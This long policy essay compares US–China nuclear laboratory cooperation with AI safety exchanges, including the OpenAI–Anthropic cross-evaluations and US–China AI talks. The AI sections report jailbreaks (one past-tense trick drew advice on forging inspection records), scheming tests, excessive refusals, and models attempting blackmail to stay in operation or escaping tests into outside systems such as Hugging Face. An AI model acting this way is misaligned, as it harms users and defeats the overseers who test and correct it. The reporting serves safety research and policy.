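In February 1994 Yang brought five people connected with the weapons programme to Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. They included General Qian Shaojun and Hu Side, who soon became head of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. They had asked to see the Nevada test site in return for the 1990 visit to Lop Nur, but the US Department of Energy refused. China still received Hecker twice that year, presumably because it valued contact with the laboratories more than access to the test site.

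On the first trip, in March, Hecker toured the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research centre in Beijing, and found its safety and security practices "lax or non-existent". In October he took four colleagues to the weapons academy's main site at Mianyang, in Sichuan. He found the scientists candid and the equipment primitive. Without his knowledge, the academy exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur on 7 October, the week of his visit. Hecker cites a recent book by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, who describes the test as a step towards missiles with several warheads.

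The Americans did learn about the safety of Chinese weapons. In a paper for the Department of Energy that May, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China relied on careful handling more than on safe design. Its warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design feature that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the high explosive goes off by accident at any single point. They also did not seem to contain the type of high explosive that is harder to set off by accident.

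Chinese scientists said they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer before China signed a test ban. This was true but incomplete. China claims to have demonstrated a less sensitive explosive in its last test, in July 1996, and the same series of tests also gave it smaller and lighter warheads.

### Counting plutonium

In July 1994 the State Department approved an exchange between the weapons laboratories, but at first limited it to non-proliferation and safeguarding nuclear material. Officials from six government bodies supervised it. Hecker had wanted to start with general science, as in Russia, and work towards weapon safety. He complains that under this arrangement Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists.

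Safeguarding nuclear material is partly bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships out 90 kg. It should have 510 kg left. If the staff measure 508 kg, either somebody has taken 2 kg or the measurement is wrong. They can't tell which if their instruments are accurate to 1%, or about 5 kg, but they can if the instruments are accurate to 0.1%. American laboratories had developed ways to measure plutonium and uranium without opening or altering the container. These methods make theft harder to hide and give little help to anybody designing a bomb.

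The Department of Energy had been teaching these methods to Chinese civilian specialists since 1984. By July 1994, five of them had completed long stays at Los Alamos or Brookhaven national laboratories. Hecker says they went on to build the foundation of China's safeguards system, which they first applied at the country's two nuclear power plants.

The laboratory exchange began with workshops in 1996, followed by joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week showing Chinese officials how guards, barriers, instruments and accounting records could work as one system. They held the demonstration at the institute Hecker had found lax four years earlier.

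These practices mattered most at the military sites, but how far they spread there is less clear. Hecker believes the cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, because the weapons academy could learn from the civilian institute. In the same history, he admits that the Americans are not sure how much the military adopted, since they lost direct contact with it in 1999.

### Regulating reactors

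Civil reactor safety was the longest-running part of the exchange. Pan writes that from 1981 the United States helped China build its nuclear safety regulator almost from nothing. By the late 1980s Chinese specialists were spending months or years at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the national laboratories, and many took senior posts when they returned. The United States helped partly because it feared that an accident in China would damage the nuclear industry everywhere.

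The relationship was also commercial. American firms had little work at home after the Three Mile Island accident, and the US government would allow reactor sales only if China accepted controls on the spread of nuclear technology. In 2006 Washington endorsed a deal for Westinghouse's new AP1000 reactor, and China became the first country to build one. Engineers applied what they learnt there to two more in Georgia. China now has more AP1000s in operation than the United States.

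New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* gives a much less favourable account, arguing that Chinese officials put growth ahead of safety, regulators could not keep up, and the industry depended considerably on stolen technology. Pan concedes part of this. American prosecutors say that Chinese hackers broke into Westinghouse while the company was negotiating a legal technology transfer, and in 2018 Washington heavily restricted nuclear exports to China.

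In the 1990s, American experts advised China on its export controls, to stop sensitive goods from reaching countries such as Pakistan. China now uses the same system to threaten the United States with restrictions on rare earths.

### Why China did not get the locks

Agnew had proposed coded locks for American weapons, now known as permissive action links (PALs), around 1960, after he found one young soldier with a rifle guarding bombs on allied aircraft in Europe. When his hosts at Lop Nur asked for help with PALs, he took the request to Washington, and officials turned it down. Not all Chinese weapons scientists felt an urgent need for the locks. The director of one weapons institute told Stillman in 1990 that Chinese discipline ruled out unauthorised use, although he agreed that the policy should change. In 1994 Chinese scientists again raised weapons safety and security, though in more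 general terms.

There are four main explanations for the American refusal.

| Explanation | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Hecker reports that officials cited the Non-Proliferation Treaty | The treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state |
| Fear of exposing American locks | The better locks are part of the weapon's design | Agnew said the basic technology was not classified |
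| Political cost | In the 1990s Washington feared Chinese spying and China's links with Pakistan and North Korea | Relations were much warmer when Agnew carried the first request |
| Weak ties between engineers | They had toured each other's sites but never worked together on a weapon problem | By 1994 scientists on both sides wanted to, and the State Department left weapon safety out |

The legal explanation is the weakest. In his 2005 interview, Agnew said that the United States had refused to help China, but he gave no legal reason. His complaint that government lawyers had used the treaty to block help with PALs was about a recent conversation on India and Pakistan.

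Secrecy is a more plausible explanation. Chinese scientists read American publications so thoroughly that by 1982 they hardly needed to be told that coded locks existed. They presumably wanted to know how to build good ones, and the Americans had reason to keep that secret.

Ding's explanation is weak ties, but those ties were weak partly because of politics. American and Russian weapons scientists signed an agreement within two years of their first conversation about warheads. The Americans and the Chinese had 16 years of contact before 1994, so they could probably have built the necessary trust if Washington had let them work on the subject. Political risk is therefore the main explanation for the 1990s. The reason for the refusal in the 1980s is still unclear.

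China could also turn to Russia, whose weapons laboratories began working with China's in 1992. The American paper of May 1994 suggested that Russia might already have helped China with permissive action links (PALs), but nobody has confirmed this. Hecker concludes from Russian publications that the two countries worked mostly on weapons science and much less on safety.

### The Cox Report

In 1995 an informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information on the W88, the warhead of an American submarine missile. The Cox Committee, which had begun by investigating the rocket reviews, reported in May 1999 that China had stolen secrets about the W88 and six other warheads, according to Kan's summary. It judged that Chinese spies had targeted the American weapons laboratories and that these "almost certainly remain penetrated". It also alleged that China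 was using the laboratory exchange to gather intelligence, according to *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023).

By then suspicion had fallen on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors charged him with moving restricted files to an insecure computer, but never with giving them to China. He spent months in solitary confinement, then pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker still considers Lee's security breaches egregious.

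The Chinese government answered the report with a demonstration on 31 May 1999, when a professional web surfer in Beijing downloaded details of advanced American warheads from an American website in front of the cameras (Laris, 1999, *Chinese Surfer Downloads U.S. Nuclear Data*). This proved that some information was public, but it did not show where the informant's information had come from.

American critics of the report had better arguments. A group at Stanford University found that some important facts in it were wrong and a number of its conclusions unwarranted. In April, a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah had already assessed the damage for the head of American intelligence. The panel agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying, including basic design information on the W88, and that this had probably sped up China's weapons work. But it thought China had more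 likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it had seen no resulting change in China's deployed missiles. It also advised the government to assess the contacts between laboratories separately, because they might be valuable for safety.

Hecker adds that nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos. He ran the laboratory for much of that period, so he is not a neutral judge. But even the Jeremiah panel's findings, which he accepts, leave open how the secrets leaked, and there is no public evidence that any leaked during an official visit. The case for ending the exchange therefore rested on what might leak during such visits. But the Americans had certainly used their own visits to collect intelligence.

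### A letter nobody would sign

The Chinese government formally broke off contact, although American agencies and Congress were also discouraging it. In January 2004 Hu told Hecker that he wanted to resume it. General Qian would agree only if a senior American official stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides.

Qian had personal reasons: many people in China believed the Cox Report, and even friends and relatives suspected the scientists who had built the country's weapons of having stolen the designs. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, wanted to resume the exchange. He could get the Bush administration to accept the word "legal" but not the claim of mutual benefit. The Obama administration would not put that claim in writing either.

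Civilian work continued without the letter. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped China better protect radioactive material at 11 facilities near the venues and removed thousands of radiation sources from other sites.

### Workshops in Beijing

Hecker moved to Stanford University in 2005 and found that as an academic he could meet the weapons scientists whom staff at his old laboratory could not. From 2014 to 2020 Stanford ran a series of joint projects with Chinese nuclear experts, many of them from the weapons academy. American foundations paid for most of the work. The meetings took place mainly in Beijing because the Chinese participants had difficulty travelling abroad after 2013.

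The organisers avoided secrets by discussing problems more than equipment. Brandt and Hecker explain that China could by then build whatever security systems it wanted, so it was more useful to discuss the threats and what a system had to do. In the first projects, up to 2016, participants analysed how to detect smuggled nuclear material and respond to a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Next, younger specialists from both countries worked through an imagined attack in exercises. In 2018 and 2019 the main subject was North Korea's nuclear programme. The pandemic stopped the meetings in early 2020.

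Chinese colleagues at first told Hecker that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China, and it took several visits to change their minds. Such visits were best suited to this kind of persuasion, and a designer could not have learned from them how to build a better lock.

The United States and China agreed in 2011 to create a nuclear security centre outside Beijing, which opened on 18 March 2016. It trains staff from China and the wider region to protect and account for nuclear material. Hecker calls it one of the most modern centres of its kind.

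The centre has outlasted the official relationship that produced it. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Department of Energy of letting China exploit American research through joint work. Hecker finds it alarmingly similar to the Cox Report.

Experts from both countries nevertheless met at the centre on 28 and 29 July 2026, as part of a Track II dialogue held several times since 2018. NTI reports that they discussed rules for small reactors, state attacks on peaceful nuclear plants, and the use of AI to detect intruders and manage data. The Chinese organisation that runs the centre co-hosted the meeting, so it could add what its specialists learnt to its own training without waiting for the governments to resume talks.

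## Safety exchange between competing AI companies

American weapons laboratories needed the US government's permission to work with Chinese scientists, but in the summer of 2025 two American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, arranged a safety exchange between themselves. Each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's models and published the results. Neither had to open its offices to the other. OpenAI (2025) called it the first major exercise of its kind between AI companies.

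### Testing a rival's models from a distance

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had already released. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI's ChatGPT used at the time. The two Claude models, o3 and o4-mini can reason, or work through a problem in writing before they answer.

The testers used an API, a connection that lets software send questions to a model over the internet. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* describes special access to versions of the models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI says both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. For instance, a filter might block a dangerous question before the model could refuse it.

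A tester using an API can see what a model does, but not how the company trained it, what other models it is developing, or how its staff respond when a test goes badly. The exercise excluded GPT-5 because OpenAI had not yet released it. But the testers chose every question themselves, which no railway delegation could do.

### What the two companies found

OpenAI's main tests and results were these:

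| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Users try to trick the model into revealing a password in its instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini |
| Facts from memory | Hard questions, with no internet access | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions. OpenAI's models answered far more and made more errors |
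| Scheming | 13 scenarios that tempt the model to cheat or lie, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. Opus 4 (when reasoning) and o4-mini did poorly |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's training to refuse. One of the simplest put the question in the past tense. When a tester asked how restaurant owners used to hide filthy kitchens from health inspectors, o4-mini explained how to stage a one-day clean-up and forge the records. The Claude models were also most vulnerable to this trick, while o3 resisted it better.

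The memory test shows why a low error rate can mislead. Opus 4 refused 62% of the questions about music and got half of the rest right, so it answered about 19% of all the questions correctly. Sonnet 4 refused 81% and got a quarter of the rest right, so it answered about 5% correctly.

OpenAI also learnt that the program marking its own jailbreak test often counted a tactful refusal as a failure. The program made this error more often with the Claude models, and after reading many of the answers, OpenAI's staff concluded that marking errors explained most of the gap between the two companies' reasoning models. A company that tests only its own models could easily miss such a fault.

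Anthropic used an AI investigator that questioned each model in 50 sessions of about 100 turns each, along with thousands of other simulated conversations and some hand-built scenarios. According to an online summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with bioweapons or terrorist attacks, often after little persuasion. Every model would attempt blackmail to stay in operation in a fictional scenario that gave it a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. The most cautious model, o3, wrongly refused in about 4% of extreme test cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

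Each company tested the other's models with tools it had built around its own. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to score the results, and its set-up may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. OpenAI had developed nearly all its scheming scenarios against its own smaller models, which made it difficult to compare Anthropic's models with its own. The most credible findings are therefore those unfavourable to the tester's own models, such as Anthropic's judgement that o3 was better behaved than Opus 4.

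There is little evidence that either company changed its models because of the exercise. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, and that GPT-5, released in early August, had improved on several of them. OpenAI did not attribute any of those improvements to Anthropic's tests.

### A second agreement that fell through

Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, claiming that OpenAI had broken a rule against using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the two events were unrelated. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

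The companies came close to a second exchange in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. A Chinese summary of the story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, says the companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement early in the year. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article for investors, cites coverage that the companies got as far as drafting contracts before abandoning the deal "for unknown reasons".

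Ehsan suggests some reasons. A tester learns where a rival's model fails, which is normally a trade secret, and could train its own model on the rival's answers. A written warning from a rival also creates legal risk, because if the company releases the model anyway and someone is harmed, the warning can be used in court to show that the company knew of the danger. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company SpaceXAI and has proposed a similar scheme, said that the liability in such a case "would be enormous". But a company's own tests can create the same kind of record, so liability alone seems an unlikely explanation.

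The promise not to keep data would have been hard to check. At Semipalatinsk in 1988, engineers dealt with a similar worry by filtering out the sensitive part of the signal before it reached the American recorder. The nearest equivalent for AI may be an outside evaluator who runs one company's tests on the other's model and passes on only the results. Both companies are expanding their work with outside evaluators. However, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

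Researchers also test rival companies' models without any such agreement. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included Anthropic staff, described models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. For a joint paper in 2025, participants in Anthropic's research fellowship and researchers from Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 scenarios. The companies whose models they tested did not have to disclose anything to one another.

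### Private warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, gives competing companies a permanent channel for warning one another. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All of them signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* summarises. It covers three kinds of information:

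- **Weaknesses in models**, such as a new jailbreak or a way of corrupting training data.
- **Threats**, such as signs that somebody is trying to break into a company's systems and reach its models.
- **Dangerous capabilities**, such as skill at hacking, helping to make biological weapons or acting without human direction.

The Forum had already tried this on a small scale. For example, when Anthropic was publishing several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

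Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which members may use the information they receive, including improving safeguards, designing safety evaluations and finding flaws in their own systems. All nine must serve safety or security. The restriction matters most for information about dangerous capabilities. If a company hears that a rival's model can break into networks by itself, its engineers learn that this is possible and can't forget it when they return to their ordinary work.

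By February 2026 the members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the arrangement to prepare guidance and test data on questions that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May it reported "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but did not describe any particular flaw that a warning had helped fix. The full agreement is not public, which makes it impossible to judge whether or how the members enforce it, as an online commenter pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*.

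The Forum's members choose what information to share, whereas a nuclear peer review can find problems that a plant's managers would rather not disclose.

The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reports to regulators, arguing that companies would share less if each warning might create a duty to report. Its members would have to make those reports, so they have an obvious interest in this argument.

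### When safety talks look like a cartel

Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to discuss slowing AI development. Companies can usually tell one another about a security flaw, since fixing it does not reduce competition. If they agree to delay new models, however, a court may treat them as a cartel restricting what customers can buy.

This became a practical question in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the frontier AI companies had since signed a joint letter on "pacing" their work. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced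 systems, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI quickly endorsed it. Anthropic also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety.

OpenAI did not think a waiver was necessary. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). He cited the airlines as a precedent. Three days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Hetzscholdt, *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem*, 2026).

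Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether the companies need special protection from antitrust law. Schnabel and Crane's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) favours a law to stop uncertainty from deterring legitimate security work. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Most of the experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

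The Frontier Model Forum's experience supports Miller on warnings, which its members have exchanged since 2025 without a waiver. But the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in June 2026 that companies needed clearer guidance on what they may share under antitrust and export-control law (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. By mid-September the proposal was part of the annual defence bill, though according to Claims Journal, any AI proposal was unlikely to pass by the end of the year. As the article describes it, the exemption would protect warnings but probably not an agreement to slow down.

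Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Common standards would make test results easier to compare. But if these three leading companies write the standards, they could choose tests that smaller competitors can't afford.

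### The quarrel over copied answers

American companies accuse Chinese developers of copying their models by distillation, which means sending a large number of questions to a strong "teacher" model and training a cheaper "student" model on the answers. This doesn't require stealing the teacher's weights. Meserole acknowledges that distillation has many legitimate uses, but objects to companies doing it on an industrial scale in breach of the teacher's terms of service. He told Congress that distillation passes on the teacher's abilities without its safeguards.

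In February 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each published material on the problem of copying. Meserole lists the Chinese company DeepSeek among the accused. In April the three companies announced that they were using the Frontier Model Forum to share ways to detect copying, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, which cites Bloomberg. All six of the Forum's members are American, so a channel for safety warnings now also helps them defend against Chinese competitors.

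Outsiders can't easily check the accusations, because the best evidence is in the American companies' records of who used their models. A resemblance between two models proves little, since a developer that trains on web pages will pick up some chatbot-written text without ever querying the original model.

If Meserole is right that the safeguards get lost, American companies have a reason to help Chinese developers put them back. The help would do less good if a developer published its model's weights, because anybody could then remove the safeguards again.

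The dispute makes it harder to repeat the 2025 exercise with a Chinese company, because that company would need the kind of access that American companies fear it would use to copy their models. Limiting the number of prompts might help, since OpenAI's jailbreak test needed about 1,200 prompts per model and its scheming test 1,300 runs, far fewer than industrial-scale copying would take. But a few thousand well-chosen answers could be useful for training, so the American company would still be taking some risk.

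## AI talks and visits between the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and did not formally discuss the subject again until September 2026. By the end of 2026, the two governments had agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other of accidents, but had published very little about how either would work.

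### Geneva, May 2024

The Geneva talks followed from the summit between Presidents Biden and Xi at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) names Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department as the leaders of the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. It lists Chinese delegates from the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

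Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The contrast was probably less sharp, since Chhabra and Center both held policy posts and three of the Chinese bodies dealt directly with technology. But the Chinese technology officials had only a supporting role, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania was in charge. That department manages relations with countries such as the United States.

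The two sides therefore wanted different things from the meeting. Geopolitechs suggests that China saw it mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, as earlier climate talks had done, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks. If an American asks how Chinese developers check whether a model can help make a biological weapon, a Chinese diplomat can take the question back to Beijing but can't describe the test. An AI specialist can't answer a complaint about export controls. In Geneva, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry.

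A year later, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results modest. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the new dialogue began, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

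The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with producing the nuclear statement. This is plausible, since Brookings says the talks focused on military uses of AI. But the presidents could agree on a principle without specialists, who would have been more useful for deciding what it meant in practice. Suppose a computer reports incoming missiles and recommends a launch, and an officer has two minutes to approve it. A human still makes the decision, but has almost no way to check the computer's advice.

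Neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post behind it survived the change of US president in 2025. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the Americans had staffed them. By contrast, the nuclear security centre outside Beijing, which had a building and permanent staff, outlasted a similar break in relations.

### A dialogue inside the trade talks

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists, and might start within four to eight weeks.

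They took about 18 weeks. In July, Reuters reported that Bessent would lead the American side in September. The consultant Paul Triolo expected a first meeting to settle little more than basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

The discussion finally took place in the United States on the weekend before Xi's state visit, as part of the eighth round of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. Chinese state media described the exchanges as candid and constructive (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)), and Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA's *US Treasury chief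 says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026)). Officials describe most meetings in such terms, and these descriptions don't show what either side learnt about the other's models.

One advantage of putting AI into the trade talks was that the negotiators already met regularly and had their presidents' confidence. Doing so also tied AI safety to tariffs, though the two countries have so far kept talking during disputes over technology. The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China on 16 November, and Trump and Xi still met three days later.

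### Two names for one dialogue

Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed about AI. The American account appears in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages from both accounts, which differ only slightly.

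| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Accidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

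"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Researchers usually reserve the word for a system far more capable than any human, so a reader could easily think the American text covered only machines that do not yet exist. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text, published the next day, used "AI" throughout. The difference hardly matters in a press release, but the two governments will need common definitions to decide which models and accidents the dialogue covers, and neither text contains any.

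The two governments' broader aims differ more than their texts do. On 28 September the Chinese foreign ministry said it wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and was willing to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)). Trump opposes global AI rules and repeated this in Shenzhen in November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A bilateral dialogue suits both positions, since China can treat it as part of a larger system and the United States as a substitute for one.

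The summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two countries' armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs but cited analysts who thought the smaller steps worthwhile.

### Did the November session take place?

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested that the reporter ask the responsible Chinese department, which she did not name (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release",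 according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government had announced a date for a separate session by 17 November.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). By early December, neither government was known to have reported a separate session of the dialogue or named anyone who attended one. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as a session, since they had promised only an "exchange". However, the presidents could not have covered model testing in much detail.

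On 20 November Bessent announced another result. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first rule is much broader, since a ship's automatic gun that shoots down an incoming missile would break it but probably not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

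### What the incident channel still lacks

Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. One purpose would be to keep one country from mistaking the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, a risk that Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has warned about. Bessent says each side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models.

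In September Berkowitz wrote that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

These gaps would matter from the first hour of an incident. Suppose an American company discovers that a model has escaped from a test and broken into servers in China, much as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The company has to decide whether to tell its own government. If it does, an official has to judge whether the break-in is serious enough to report to China, find the right office in Beijing and choose how much to reveal. A list of the affected servers would help China find the damage. An explanation of how the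 model got in would help more, but it would also teach China a method of attack.

After the failed Soviet launch of April 1975, Lunney and Bushuyev spoke by telephone within three days. Each knew whom to call and understood enough engineering to ask useful questions. A duty officer with no knowledge of AI could pass on a warning but not tell whether it made sense.

The governments need a reporting threshold high enough that routine faults don't obscure serious warnings, but low enough that neither side has an excuse for silence. They also have to decide whether misuse counts. Bessent has complained that attackers use "dangerous" Chinese models to break into computers, and China might reasonably reply that it can't report every crime committed with a model anyone can download.

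Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted an international convention that requires a country to report the time, place and type of any nuclear accident whose radiation could affect its neighbours. No public agreement requires the United States or China to report even that much about an AI accident. It is also unknown whether the country that receives a warning must reply, share what it finds or hold back from retaliation while it investigates.

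An AI accident would also be easier to keep secret than a reactor accident. Other countries could tell roughly where Chernobyl's fallout came from, but the victim of a computer break-in may not learn whose AI model was responsible, or even that one was involved. The channel will therefore depend heavily on each side's willingness to report accidents that the other might never trace to it.

### Who can test a model and speak for a government?

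Asia Society's roadmap addresses the problem of finding the right counterparts, which better rules for the channel would not solve. A useful counterpart needs access to frontier models, the skill to test them and the authority to make commitments, and no single body in either country clearly has all three.

| Body | Can it test a frontier model? | Can it speak for its government? |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | No | Yes. Bessent leads the talks |
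| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US Commerce Department) | Yes. In 2025 it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek | Only on technical matters |
| Chinese commerce ministry | No | Yes, within the trade talks |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | It requires security assessments before companies release chatbots to the public, but these have dealt largely with forbidden content | Yes, as a regulator |
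| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes. It has tested models for dangerous abilities | No |

China also has an association of research institutes, founded in early 2025, that represents it in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes. It brings together people who could explain a test, but it is not a regulator.

The agencies leading the talks have also changed. The National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States in 2024, and the Treasury led in 2026. China's foreign ministry led in Geneva, but its trade negotiators held the September 2026 talks, and the next month the foreign ministry was referring questions elsewhere. Each change makes it harder for specialists to get to know one another, and Ding considers that familiarity essential for sharing anything complicated.

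The warhead exchange and Apollo–Soyuz both solved this with an upper level of people who had their governments' authority and a lower level of working specialists. For AI, the upper level now exists, at least on paper, but neither government has named a working group below it.

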